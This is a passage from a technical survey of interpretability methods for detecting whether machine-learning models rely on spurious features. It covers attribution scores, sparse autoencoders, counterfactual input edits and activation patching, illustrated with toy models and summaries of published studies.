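The first three models have the same score, but a small increase in the feature raises f₁'s output, lowers f₂'s and leaves f₃'s unchanged. f₄ has a score of 0 even though its output is as sensitive to the feature as f₂'s.

The theorem generalises this. A user wants to know which of two behaviours a model shows when feature j moves within a distance δ of its current value, for example "the output stays the same" or "the output changes". There are two conditions:

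1. The feature can vary continuously over a range wider than δ on both sides, and part of the baseline lies in that range but outside δ.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough to contain either behaviour near x together with any continuous two-piece linear behaviour farther away. Moderately large neural networks satisfy this if the behaviours near x are themselves piecewise linear.

Then, for every rule that decides between the two behaviours from complete and linear scores alone,

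specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity here is the chance of detecting a change when there is one, and specificity is the chance of reporting no change when there is none, each taken for the model where it is lowest. A coin toss that ignores the model reaches the theorem's upper limit, where the two add up to 1. The proof constructs a model for any combination of local behaviour and score, so the behaviour can't be inferred from the score. For example, the score can't be used to tell whether the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray affect a diagnosis.

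The theorem covers the worst case, and attributions could be more reliable for the networks that training actually produces, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test, including tests for sensitivity to a feature. On the five tabular datasets, gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better. On the three image datasets, every method was near chance, but the features there were single pixels, and someone worried that a model relies on a hospital tag usually wants to know about the whole tag. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attribution fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scores for whole groups can succeed.

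The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, which has no baseline. The gradient correctly detects sensitivity to small enough changes, but it can mislead about larger ones.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the model directly. Suppose the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature. If some value within δ moves the output by ε, then n random trials all miss the effect with a probability of at most

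(1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

For ten features and L = 1, they calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a 1% change in output from a 5% change in the features more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

### Spurious features that nobody suspects

People have used attribution maps, which colour each part of an image by its attribution score, to expose shortcuts such as a snowy background in pictures of wolves. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether this works when the user doesn't already know what to look for.

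In one study, researchers planted a spurious signal in one class of training images: a hospital tag, stripes, or a blurred background. The tasks were to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. To check that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They called the network spurious if it then assigned more than 85% of these images to the class with the planted signal, and normal if, for every signal and class, fewer than 10% switched.

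An ideal map for a spurious network highlights only the signal. On hand X-rays with the tag, maps from spurious networks had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to this ideal, on a scale where 1 means identical, so someone looking for a tag would have seen it. But maps from normal networks also highlighted the tag. Their similarity to the same ideal was 0.46 to 0.61 on hand X-rays and 0.73 to 0.81 on dog photographs. The methods worked poorly for the blurred background even when the user knew about it.

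A user who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without one. On such hand X-rays, maps from spurious and normal networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four attribution methods, and 0.75 for the other. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps gave no warning, although their own scale treats 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so the maps did differ for those three methods. But a user can't tell from a difference which network is defective, and usually has no normal network to compare with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from spurious and normal networks and reaches a more optimistic conclusion about some methods.

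Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate whether dog-breed classifiers should be deployed, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). When people weren't warned about spurious signals, their median rating for a network that relied on them was 4 without explanations. It was 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation tested, which was still not low enough to reject the network. After a warning, the median fell to 2 for only one kind, which measures how the output responds to a concept the user has named in advance.

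### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and concept methods need somebody to name a property first. A *sparse autoencoder* produces its own list. It is a second, smaller-purpose network that rewrites a vector of activations r as a combination of many possible parts, only a few of which are active at a time:

a = σ(W r + b), r ≈ V a + c.

Here σ is a simple nonlinear function, and a has far more entries than r. Training chooses W, V, b and c so that the reconstruction is accurate and most entries of a are zero. Researchers call each entry a *latent*. To label a latent, they typically show a language model some texts in which it is active and ask what the texts have in common. They then test how well the label predicts where the latent is active in other texts.

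Reconstruction and labelling both depend on the activations alone, so an autoencoder can't tell M3 from M4 any better than a probe can.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested what good labels show. They replaced the weights of Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers, which removed everything the models had learned. They trained sparse autoencoders on both the randomized and original models, and had another language model label 100 latents from each autoencoder.

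In the largest model, the labels for the random network predicted activity about as well as those for the trained one. The gap was clearer in the smallest models. Scores fell to near chance when Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of every word a new random vector, so the method does not give high scores to everything. A random network that receives consistent word vectors preserves much of the structure of its input, and the autoencoder can find that structure.

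However, latents in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular words at every depth, whereas those in the trained networks became less tied to single words in later layers. A readable label for a latent is therefore weak evidence that the network learned the feature, and no evidence that its output depends on the feature. Labels may also fail outside the data that produced the latents. Lee and colleagues mention a refusal latent that researchers found with chat-formatted text and that did not carry over to ordinary web text.

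### Comparing scores with interventions

Three studies from 2026 checked correlational scores against what happened when researchers changed something. The results were mostly poor, for different reasons.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied chains of thought, the reasoning that language models write before an answer, in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*. They had five models answer questions from four datasets both directly and after reasoning. They used a sparse autoencoder to find which latents were active at the answer in each run, and three scores to measure how much the two sets overlapped. For the causal measure, they subtracted the shared latents from the direct run's activations and recorded how far the answer's probability fell.

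The overlap was generally high, but its rank correlation with the causal effect was "negligible to weak" and in some early layers negative. On the best of the three scores, cases with above-median overlap had an above-median effect 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Still, removing the shared latents lowered the answer's probability far more than removing the same number of other active latents at random. The correlational evidence located the important latents but did not indicate how important they were in a given case. Choosing the most strongly active latents would have located them slightly better.

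Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, examined mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router picks a few of them for each word. To shrink such a model, engineers delete the experts that look least important by some statistic, such as how often the router picks them. The paper tested four of these statistics at five layers in each of three models. At 200 positions in a text, it compared how much the prediction of the next word worsened when the highest-ranked active expert was removed and when the lowest-ranked one was removed instead.

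None of the 60 combinations of statistic and layer showed a reliable advantage. The difference between removing the top-ranked and the bottom-ranked expert was always less than 0.23 standard deviations. A control ranked experts by the weight the router gave them at that specific position. This ranking predicted the damage only in the last layer of one model, OLMoE, where the difference was 0.231 standard deviations (95% interval 0.09 to 0.37).

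The control is meant to show that the experiment could have detected an effect, but it only just does so. One of the 60 ordinary results had almost the same interval as the control, 0.08 to 0.36, and was counted as noise because a second statistical test did not confirm it at the strict threshold. Most layers also had little to predict. In tests of six OLMoE layers, removing seven of the eight active experts hardly mattered in any tested layer from the first to the tenth. The test also covers only positions where an expert is active. Deleting an expert entirely may do more harm if the router picks it often, because its absence affects more words, even if it is no more important each time. The study undermines the claim that these statistics identify experts that matter for a particular word, but it doesn't show that deleting experts by how often the router picks them is a mistake.

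*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports a more favourable result for OLMoE. Its researchers labelled experts automatically, wrote new prompts from the labels, and found that the labelled expert was usually the largest contributor to the expected word, or at least among the top eight. But OLMoE uses only eight experts at a time, so a place in the top eight shows little more than that the router picked the expert. The researchers also measured contribution with an attribution score and did not test what would happen without the expert.

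The clearest failure of correlational evidence is in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, where Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment in which correlation should mislead. They trained a model that reads images and text on simple pictures with two features. One feature correlated positively with the label throughout. The other correlated negatively with the label in training (−0.8) but positively in the pictures used for the audit. They measured each feature's true effect by changing it.

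A method that only correlated features with the model's outputs correctly identified whether the second feature raised or lowered the output in 18% of 60 trials, far worse than guessing. In the audit pictures, that feature appeared alongside high outputs that the other feature was causing. The researchers' own method was right in 92% of trials. It finds a direction in the activations for a concept, much as a linear probe does, and then uses the gradient to measure how the output changes along that direction. Both methods worked well when the training and audit pictures had the same correlations. However, the gradient-based method's scores did not track the true effects of features such as left versus right.

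### Where correlational evidence is enough

Such methods are fast, which makes them good for screening. Janizek and colleagues could rank tens of thousands of concepts, including the 20,000 most common English words, without deciding beforehand which ones to suspect. When they applied the ranking to a model that classified skin lesions, "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (spots of bleeding under the skin) came near the top. Both names were wrong, because the images that matched them best showed the blue or purple ink that dermatologists use to mark a lesion before a biopsy. The ranking thus led the researchers to a shortcut that nobody had listed in advance, and they then confirmed it by drawing ink marks on pictures of plain skin. They describe their method as a tool for generating hypotheses, which people must interpret and test.

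Ravichander and colleagues note that negative results can be stronger evidence than positive ones. If every path from the input to the output passes through a set of activations, and those activations don't change with Z, then the output can't depend on Z. In M1, for example, h₁ doesn't change with Z, so M1 can't rely on the side cue.

A failed probe doesn't prove that the activations are unaffected by the variable it was trained to predict. The probe may be too simple to decode a complicated representation, or it may cover the activations for one word while the information is carried by those for another. Even a perfect probe can fail. Suppose X and Z are independent, each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and an activation is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The activation is then 1 half the time whatever Z is, so a probe for Z scores 50%, even though the activation changes every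 time Z does if X is held fixed. Giving the probe X as a second input solves this case, because X and the activation together determine Z.

The tester also needs examples in which the property varies. In the toy data R is always 0, so the data cannot be used to train a probe for R. A tester who thought of R could create inputs with R = 1, and would then find that M5 stores R and M1 does not. Correlations across many separately trained models can provide another kind of evidence.

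## Editing the input to test for a spurious feature

The simplest causal test of whether a model relies on a feature is to change that feature in an input, hold the rest fixed, and check whether the output changes. This requires no access to the model's activations. If the model is deterministic and the edit changed nothing else, a single changed output proves that the model relies on the feature, but an unchanged output is harder to interpret.

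### The average causal effect and the direction of an edit

The *average causal effect* of the side cue Z is the mean change in the output when Z goes from 0 to 1 and everything else stays as it was:

ACE = E[f(X, 1, R) − f(X, 0, R)].

Suppose the two inputs in the toy data are equally common. A tester can add the side cue to (0, 0, 0) or remove it from (1, 1, 0), and the average effect is the mean of the two differences.

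| Model | Output when Z is added to (0, 0, 0) | Output when Z is removed from (1, 1, 0) | Average causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | stays 0 | stays 1 | 0 |
| M2 | 0 becomes 1 | 1 becomes 0 | 1 |
| M3 | stays 0 | stays 1 | 0 |
| M4 | 0 becomes 1 | stays 1 | 1/2 |
| M5 | stays 0 | stays 1 | 0 |

The tester has to add the side cue as well as remove it, because M4 passes a test that only removes it. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) define separate average effects for inputs that already have a feature and inputs that lack it, and warn that the two can differ substantially. For M4, the average effect is 0 for inputs that have the side cue and 1 for inputs that lack it.

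An edit can expose M5 only if it sets R to 1, but changing R alone is not enough. If the tester changes only R in (0, 0, 0) or (1, 1, 0), X and Z still agree and M5 still gives the right answer. The tester has to change R and one of the cues together, so editing the data one feature at a time will never expose M5.

### Restaurant reviews edited by hand

Features of real text are harder to change than a binary cue. Before language models could do the editing, researchers paid people to do it. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and asked crowdworkers to rewrite them as if the food, service, ambiance or noise had been different. In a simplified example, a review that praises the lobster and complains about a rude waiter is rewritten so that it still praises the lobster but describes a friendly waiter. The collection grew to 15,089 texts,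 and five people gave each one an overall rating from 1 to 5 stars.

These ratings show how much a feature ought to matter. Changing the food from bad to good raised people's ratings by 1.84 stars on average. The same change raised predictions by 1.90 stars for BERT, a small language model from 2018 that the researchers had trained on the rating task. For service the figures were 0.98 and 1.42, and for ambiance 0.93 and 1.27. Abraham and colleagues describe the two sets of effects as well aligned, but BERT gave service about 45% more weight than people did. The two averages may cover somewhat different reviews. If they are comparable, BERT relied too heavily on service, a core feature, and a test for spurious features alone would miss that error.

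The edits also provided a standard for grading explanation methods, including a version of SHAP that scores concepts. Most of these methods predicted an edit's effect less accurately than a simple baseline, which found another real review with the desired combination of aspects and compared the model's outputs on the two reviews.

### How UNMASK finds and tests shortcuts

Language models can now propose the features as well as write the edits. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the whole process and applied it mainly to MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. A model must decide whether the first sentence, the premise, implies the second, the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). They tested BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of similar design. The process has five steps:

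1. **Proposing candidates.** GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and suggests superficial patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any sentence pair, such as "the hypothesis contains *no*, *not* or *never*". This gave 625 candidates.
2. **Filtering.** Removing duplicates left 395, checking and repairing the code left 301, and merging patterns that occur in much the same examples left 172. Statistical tests on one part of a 5,000-example sample, repeated on the rest, then looked for patterns that go along with a particular label. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten that scored best on a mixture of strength, frequency and precision.
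3. **Screening on counter-examples.** For each pattern and its associated label, they select examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. They check whether the model wrongly predicts the associated label more often there than when the pattern is absent.
4. **Editing.** GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The line of code checks that the pattern is gone. A different language model, Qwen3-32B, judges the label of the new text without being told the old one. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.
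5. **Comparing.** For each pair of texts they compute the shift in the probability that the model gives to the associated label: Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text). A pattern counts as a shortcut if the average probability falls by more than 3 percentage points and a paired t-test gives p < 0.01.

The screening step is still observational. Sentences with "never" may differ from other sentences in many ways, and any of these could cause the extra errors. All ten patterns passed the screening on both models, but editing the inputs confirmed only nine on BERT and six on RoBERTa. The researchers then retrained each model from two other random starting points and confirmed the same patterns.

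The table shows five of the ten. The odds ratio compares the odds of the associated label with and without the pattern, so a ratio of 1 means no association.

| Pattern (associated label) | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Mean shift on BERT, in points | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words (entailment) | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | confirmed | confirmed |
| Negation word in the hypothesis (contradiction) | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | confirmed | confirmed |
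| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis (contradiction) | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | confirmed | not confirmed |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" (contradiction) | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | confirmed | not confirmed |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis (contradiction) | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | not confirmed | not confirmed |

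The last row is poor evidence that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee reliance, though Ravuru and Srivastava cite it as proof. Its mean shift is larger than the −6.8 of a pattern that passed, and it failed because only 27 usable pairs were left. They calculate that a test with that few pairs would detect an effect of the observed size only 34% of the time. RoBERTa's result on the third pattern is better evidence. The same 78 edits that affected BERT (p = 0.0025) had no detectable effect on RoBERTa (p = 0.91), although both models had learned from the same data.

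The "nine of ten" may not be nine separate shortcuts, because GPT-4o removes patterns together when several occur in one example. Any hypothesis that contains "no" or "none" also contains a negation word, so the third pattern never occurs without the second. The shift measured for one may therefore come from removing the other. Ravuru and Srivastava describe their figures as upper bounds on each pattern's contribution.

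The process only removes patterns, and on MNLI it removes them from examples whose correct label is the one associated with the pattern. This is the edit from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 0, 0), which M4 passes. Real models output graded probabilities, so a small shift may be visible even when the answer stays the same, but the weakness remains. HANS, a test set of sentence pairs built to mislead models that rely on shared words, covers the opposite case, where the pattern is present but the associated label is wrong. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer thanked the judge", although both use the same words. On non-entailed pairs of this type, BERT was right 9.5% of the time and RoBERTa 80.5%. The removal test had confirmed that both models rely on shared words but showed no sign of this difference.

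The same problem affects the results for film reviews. Words such as "excellent" and "terrible" correlated strongly with the rating, but removing them while preserving the review's sentiment hardly changed BERT's output. None of the 13 patterns tested on two datasets passed, and the mean shifts were under one point. Ravuru and Srivastava take this to mean that BERT doesn't exploit these words. However, an edited review that is still positive must contain other signs of approval, and if any one of several signs is enough for the model, removing one will not change its output. Adding "excellent" to a negative review would better test whether BERT uses the word.

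### Measuring effects on activations

Editing an input can also show what changes inside a model. In *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) changed the grammatical gender or number of nouns in real Spanish sentences. Their program used each sentence's grammatical structure to find and change the other words that must agree with the noun, so "el programador talentoso" (the talented programmer) became "la programadora talentosa". For each sentence, they subtracted the activations for the feminine version from those for the masculine version. The mean of these differences is a vector, which they used as the average causal effect of gender.

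They compared the causal estimate with the correlational one, which is the mean for sentences that were originally masculine minus the mean for those that were originally feminine. The causal estimates agreed closely between two collections of text, while the correlational ones were less stable. Masculine and feminine nouns tend to appear in different contexts, which vary from one collection to another.

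The edits also revealed an error in probing. Probes that predicted a noun's gender from activations summarising the whole sentence were right more than 90% of the time on the original sentences. When Amini and colleagues added the edited ones, accuracy fell to around 60%, close to chance. In one edited sentence, a man gives birth to six babies, and a probe that has learned to associate birth with feminine nouns predicts the wrong gender.

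As M3 shows, a change in activations does not necessarily change the output. Amini and colleagues did measure outputs in one experiment, where they hid an adjective and had a multilingual version of RoBERTa predict it. The word for "beautiful" was typically more probable after a feminine noun, and the word for "rational" after a masculine one.

### Edits that change several features at once

All these tests assume that an edit changes only its target. Human edits to the restaurant reviews were often substantial rewrites, and *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) describes them as "approximate counterfactuals". Edits by language models are no more precise. In an example from Ravuru and Srivastava, the original hypothesis is that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". In the edited version,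 the temples "cannot" take that form because the style "is unknown". The negation remains, but the edit counts as removing the negation words because the list in the code doesn't include "cannot".

One response is to inspect the edits. A graduate-level reviewer checked 100 edits that UNMASK had accepted and found that 94 preserved the correct label and 98 removed the pattern. Such checks catch clear failures, but nobody can list every property that should have stayed the same.

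Reber and colleagues edit each text twice to cancel out unintended changes. They study reward models, which score a chatbot's responses during training, and estimate how much a given attribute of a response affects its score. GPT-4o, which makes the edits, tends to correct spelling mistakes whatever else it is asked to change. So they have it rewrite a response to flip the attribute, then rewrite the result to flip it back, and they compare the scores of the two rewrites. Both rewrites have corrected spelling, so the correction doesn't affect the comparison.

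They tested the method on an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. Rewritten to start with a consonant, it scored −5.6, and rewritten again to start with a vowel, it still scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, 0. Over the whole dataset, as they added more typos, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero while the single-rewrite estimate became more biased.

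The proof that this works assumes that the accidental changes are equally likely in both directions of rewriting, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the attribute's effect. M4 violates the second assumption. Suppose a rewriter that changes Z also always sets X to 1. Both rewrites then have X = 1, so M4 outputs 1 for both, and the estimated effect of Z is 0 instead of 1/2.

UNMASK compares each original with a single rewrite, so part of the shift it measures could come from GPT-4o's rephrasing in general. Rewriting the film reviews barely affected BERT, which is some evidence against this, but they are a different task. Applying the double rewrite to MNLI would be a better check.

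### Inputs unlike anything in the training data

An edit that separates two features usually produces a kind of input the model has never seen, such as (1, 0, 0). This is partly the purpose, but if the output changes, it may be because the input is unfamiliar and not because the model relies on the edited feature.

In *Causal-HalBench*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that read images and text report an object because the things that usually appear beside it are in the image. They used an image generator to replace an object with one that rarely occurs in that setting, producing 1,387 edited images from 757 originals. They then asked the models about other objects. LLaVA-NEXT-8B correctly confirmed objects present in both versions 90.9% of the time before the edit and 86.4% after it. Kimi-VL-A3B correctly denied that absent objects were present 75.2% of the time before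 the edit and 85.4% after it.

Xu and colleagues attribute both changes to removing a misleading companion object. The generator may leave visible flaws or damage neighbouring objects, so they discarded poor images by hand and used a separate model to check that the new object was recognisable. These checks don't exclude a simpler explanation. If flawed images make a model more inclined to answer "no", it will miss more objects that are present and correctly deny more that are absent, which would produce both changes. A control could replace the object with another common companion, which would leave similar flaws but preserve the usual association.

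*ISAAC* (Tarantino, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests models that predict whether a drug interacts with a protein. It edits parts of the input that prior knowledge marks as relevant, then, as a control, makes the same kind of edit to an equal number of parts chosen at random from elsewhere and compares the effects. Both edited inputs are artificial to a similar degree, so a difference in the model's response is easier to attribute to the parts themselves. Models with similar accuracy differed substantially on this measure. However, the method depends on the prior knowledge and can't show that a part outside the marked region is irrelevant.

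Simple sentence templates avoid accidental changes, but an effect measured accurately on them may not hold for natural text. Amini and colleagues found little similarity between the average effect of gender in templated sentences and its average effect in natural text.

### Features that nobody suspects

An input test can only examine features that somebody has proposed. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, used a language model to propose them. They looked for features that affect a model's decisions about job candidates, loans and university applicants but that the model does not cite in its written reasoning. The proposing model received 30 inputs per task and none of the decisions. For each proposed feature, a language model wrote one version of each input that strengthened the feature and one that weakened or removed it. Another language model discarded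 the 42% of features whose edits seemed to change something else as well.

Across seven models making decisions, the method found known effects of gender and ethnicity, as well as effects that earlier manual work on these tasks had not covered. QwQ-32B's interview rate rose by 4.0 percentage points when résumés showed better Spanish, although the job did not call for it. Two Gemma models' loan approval rates rose by 3.3 and 4.4 points when the application was written formally. The method also detected 34 of 40 secret preferences that the researchers planted in a model through its instructions. It missed the other six because a filter wrongly judged that the model had mentioned the concept.

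Arcuschin and colleagues concede that their method doesn't test biases the language model fails to propose. UNMASK searches more narrowly, because each candidate must be expressible as a line of code. Ravuru and Srivastava note that this excludes topic, style and other features that depend on meaning. In both methods, a language model reads examples to propose candidates, and UNMASK also requires a pattern to occur often enough to show a correlation. M5's marker is 0 in every example, so UNMASK couldn't find it even with a better proposing model. People can add their own concepts to Arcuschin and colleagues' method, but they would need some reason to suspect R.

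### Averages that hide opposite effects

An average effect of zero can hide opposite effects on individual inputs. If adding a sentence to 2,500 loan applications turns 100 rejections into approvals and 100 approvals into rejections, the average effect is zero even though the edit changed 200 decisions.

Arcuschin and colleagues' statistical test would not flag this sentence. The test reports a bias only if the number of decisions that flip in one direction differs from the number that flip in the other. It is designed this way because, if a model samples its answers at random, some decisions will flip even when the edit has no effect, and these flips should be about equally common in both directions. With one answer per version, real effects that cancel look the same as noise. To tell them apart, a tester could run each version many times, or reuse the same random numbers for both.

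The result can also depend on which inputs are edited. Every gender effect that Arcuschin and colleagues found favoured women, but their hiring task used only a software engineering job. They have not tested whether the preference would reverse for other occupations. If it does, an average over many jobs could be near zero.

Tarantino and colleagues' score also lets opposite effects cancel, because it takes the median of the positive and negative responses to each input's edits. They intend a low score to mean that a model's responses lack a consistent direction, which is different from ignoring the feature. The sizes of the individual changes, before averaging, are better evidence of reliance.

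## Causal mediation and interventions inside the model

Editing an input can show that a model relies on a feature, but not which parts of the network carry the feature's influence to the output. A *mediator* is an internal variable through which an input feature affects the output. Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through a chosen mediator and how much bypasses it. Unlike a probe, this analysis can distinguish M3 from M4.

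### Total, direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. The drug therefore has a direct effect on recovery and an indirect effect through aspirin.

To define these effects for a network, let y(x, h) be the output when the input is x and the mediator has the value h. Let h(x) be the value that the mediator takes by itself on input x. When the input changes from x₀ to x₁, the three effects are:

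- Total effect: TE = y(x₁, h(x₁)) − y(x₀, h(x₀))
- Natural direct effect: NDE = y(x₁, h(x₀)) − y(x₀, h(x₀))
- Natural indirect effect: NIE = y(x₀, h(x₁)) − y(x₀, h(x₀))

The total effect is the change in the model's output when the input changes and the mediator changes with it. The direct effect is the change in output when the input changes but the mediator keeps its original value. The indirect effect is the change in output when the input stays the same but the mediator takes the value it would have had on the new input. Researchers usually average each effect over many inputs.

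Natural effects are hard to measure in people because an experimenter would have to observe the same patient both with and without a drug, but an experimenter can run a network on the same input with and without an intervention.

The direct and indirect effects do not always add up to the total. The difference is

TE − NDE − NIE = [y(x₁, h(x₁)) − y(x₁, h(x₀))] − [y(x₀, h(x₁)) − y(x₀, h(x₀))].

The first bracket is the mediator's effect on the new input, and the second is its effect on the old input. These effects are equal in a linear model, so the two parts sum to the total. The effects can differ when the mediator interacts with something else in the input.

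Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The drug cures this patient, so the total effect is 1. The direct effect is 0, because the drug fails without aspirin. If aspirin does nothing by itself, the indirect effect is also 0.

A less extreme example comes from Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*. A training programme raises the share of students who do more than three hours of homework a week from 40% to 75%. The pass rates are:

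| | Little homework | More than three hours |
|---|---|---|
| Without the programme | 20% | 30% |
| With the programme | 40% | 80% |

The programme raises the overall pass rate by 46 percentage points. If students did no more homework than before, the programme would raise the rate by 32 points (the direct effect). The extra homework without the programme would raise it by 3.5 points (the indirect effect). These effects sum to 35.5 points, less than the total of 46, because homework helps more when students are also in the programme.

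Without the increase in homework, the programme would lose 14 points (TE − NDE), or 30% of its effect, while the increase in homework alone would produce about 8% of the effect. Pearl calls these the necessary and sufficient components of mediation.

*Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) describes two ways to make the parts add up, each of which measures one part after the other change has already happened. For example, defining the indirect effect as TE − NDE would attribute all 14 points to homework. Pearl objects that this makes the indirect effect redundant and harder to compare with the direct one. Anyone testing a network can avoid the choice by reporting both values of the indirect effect, which are 14 and 3.5 in this example.

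### M4 in numbers

M4 stores h₁ = X and h₂ = Z and outputs "h₁ or h₂". Suppose that R is 0 throughout, so that an input is just a pair (X, Z), and that the input changes from (0, 0) to (1, 1). With h₂ as the mediator,

- TE = (1 or 1) − (0 or 0) = 1
- NDE = (1 or 0) − (0 or 0) = 1
- NIE = (0 or 1) − (0 or 0) = 1

The direct and indirect effects sum to 2, twice the total. The results for h₁ are the same.

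Patching either cue alone into (0, 0) changes the output from 0 to 1, so each cue looks sufficient. Removing either cue alone from (1, 1) leaves the output at 1, so neither looks necessary. Only removing both changes the output to 0.

The next table shows the results for the activation that stores the side cue in each model. M1 stores only X, so it has no such activation.

| Model | Total effect | Change when the experimenter adds the activation at (0, 0): NIE | Loss when the experimenter removes it at (1, 1): TE − NDE |
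|---|---|---|---|
| M2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| M3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| M4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| M5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

As with edits to the input, a tester who only removes the side cue can't tell M4 from M3.

### Activation patching, run by run

Activation patching is the usual way to measure these effects in a real network. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find the components that identify the landmark, an experimenter needs a second prompt that differs only in the landmark, such as "The Louvre is in", which the model completes with "Paris". The paper calls the first prompt clean and the second corrupted.

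*Denoising* copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted one:

1. Run the clean prompt and save the activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one. The later layers compute as usual.
4. Check how far the output has moved from "Paris" towards "Rome".

If "Rome" returns, the patched activation was sufficient to restore the original behaviour.

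*Noising* is the reverse procedure. The experimenter saves the activations from a run on "The Louvre is in", copies one of them into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and checks whether the model stops answering "Rome". If it does, the original activation was necessary for the answer.

With the corrupted prompt as x₀ and the clean one as x₁, denoising measures NIE and noising measures TE − NDE. These two quantities differed in the homework example, so the two directions of patching need not agree. M4 is what Heimersheim and Nanda call an OR gate, where denoising finds both inputs and noising finds neither. The reverse is true of an AND gate, where the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1.

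They also describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head, a component that moves information between words, copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then recognises the combination. When the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising shows that the head, the neuron and the word "Peace" are all necessary, but of the three, only the neuron is sufficient when denoised. Its saved activation already includes the results of all earlier steps, so a late component can look sufficient even if it only carries out the last step.

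Some experimenters use ablation instead of patching, setting an activation to zero or to its average over a dataset. This doesn't need a second prompt, but it removes everything the component carries. Patching changes only what differs between the two prompts. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish the two people, but would miss components that only detect that the sentence is about a political leader.

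Patching has since become a standard software tool. *reward-lens* (2026) applies it to reward models, using the pairs of preferred and rejected responses in their training datasets as the clean and corrupted inputs. The library uses noising by default and describes denoising as "the symmetric choice". Heimersheim and Nanda warn against this view because the two directions can give very different results. With the default setting, both of M4's cues would score zero.

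### What a positive result rules out

If patching a component changes the output, the rest of the network responds to that component, at least on that input and for that patched value. The component therefore differs from h₂ in M3, which has no effect on the output.

But a positive result doesn't show which feature the component carries. In the toy data, M1's only activation is X and M2's is Z, and both change from 0 to 1 together with the output. Patching between (0, 0) and (1, 1) therefore shows that the activation is necessary and sufficient in both models, so it can't distinguish the correct model from the one that relies entirely on the shortcut.

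The experimenter needs a pair of inputs that differ only in the side cue, such as (0, 0) and (0, 1). M1's activation is the same on both, so patching it has no effect, while patching M2's activation changes the output. Internal interventions, like edits to the input, therefore require someone to separate the two features.

Even with such a pair, an indirect effect doesn't prove that changing the feature would change the output. Pearl discusses a birth-control pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancies, which make thrombosis more likely, so its direct and indirect effects work in opposite directions. If they cancelled exactly, the total effect would be zero. A tester should therefore measure the total effect as well.

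Other pathways may be able to do what the component does, as in M4, and real networks contain backup components that take over when another one fails. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that a patch can also mislead by making the network respond to a direction in its activations that it doesn't normally use.

Finally, the result applies only to the inputs that the experimenter tested. M5 looks the same as M3 in the table because R is 0 on those inputs. Ablating the activation that stores R wouldn't distinguish the two models, because that activation is already 0.

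### Gender bias in GPT-2

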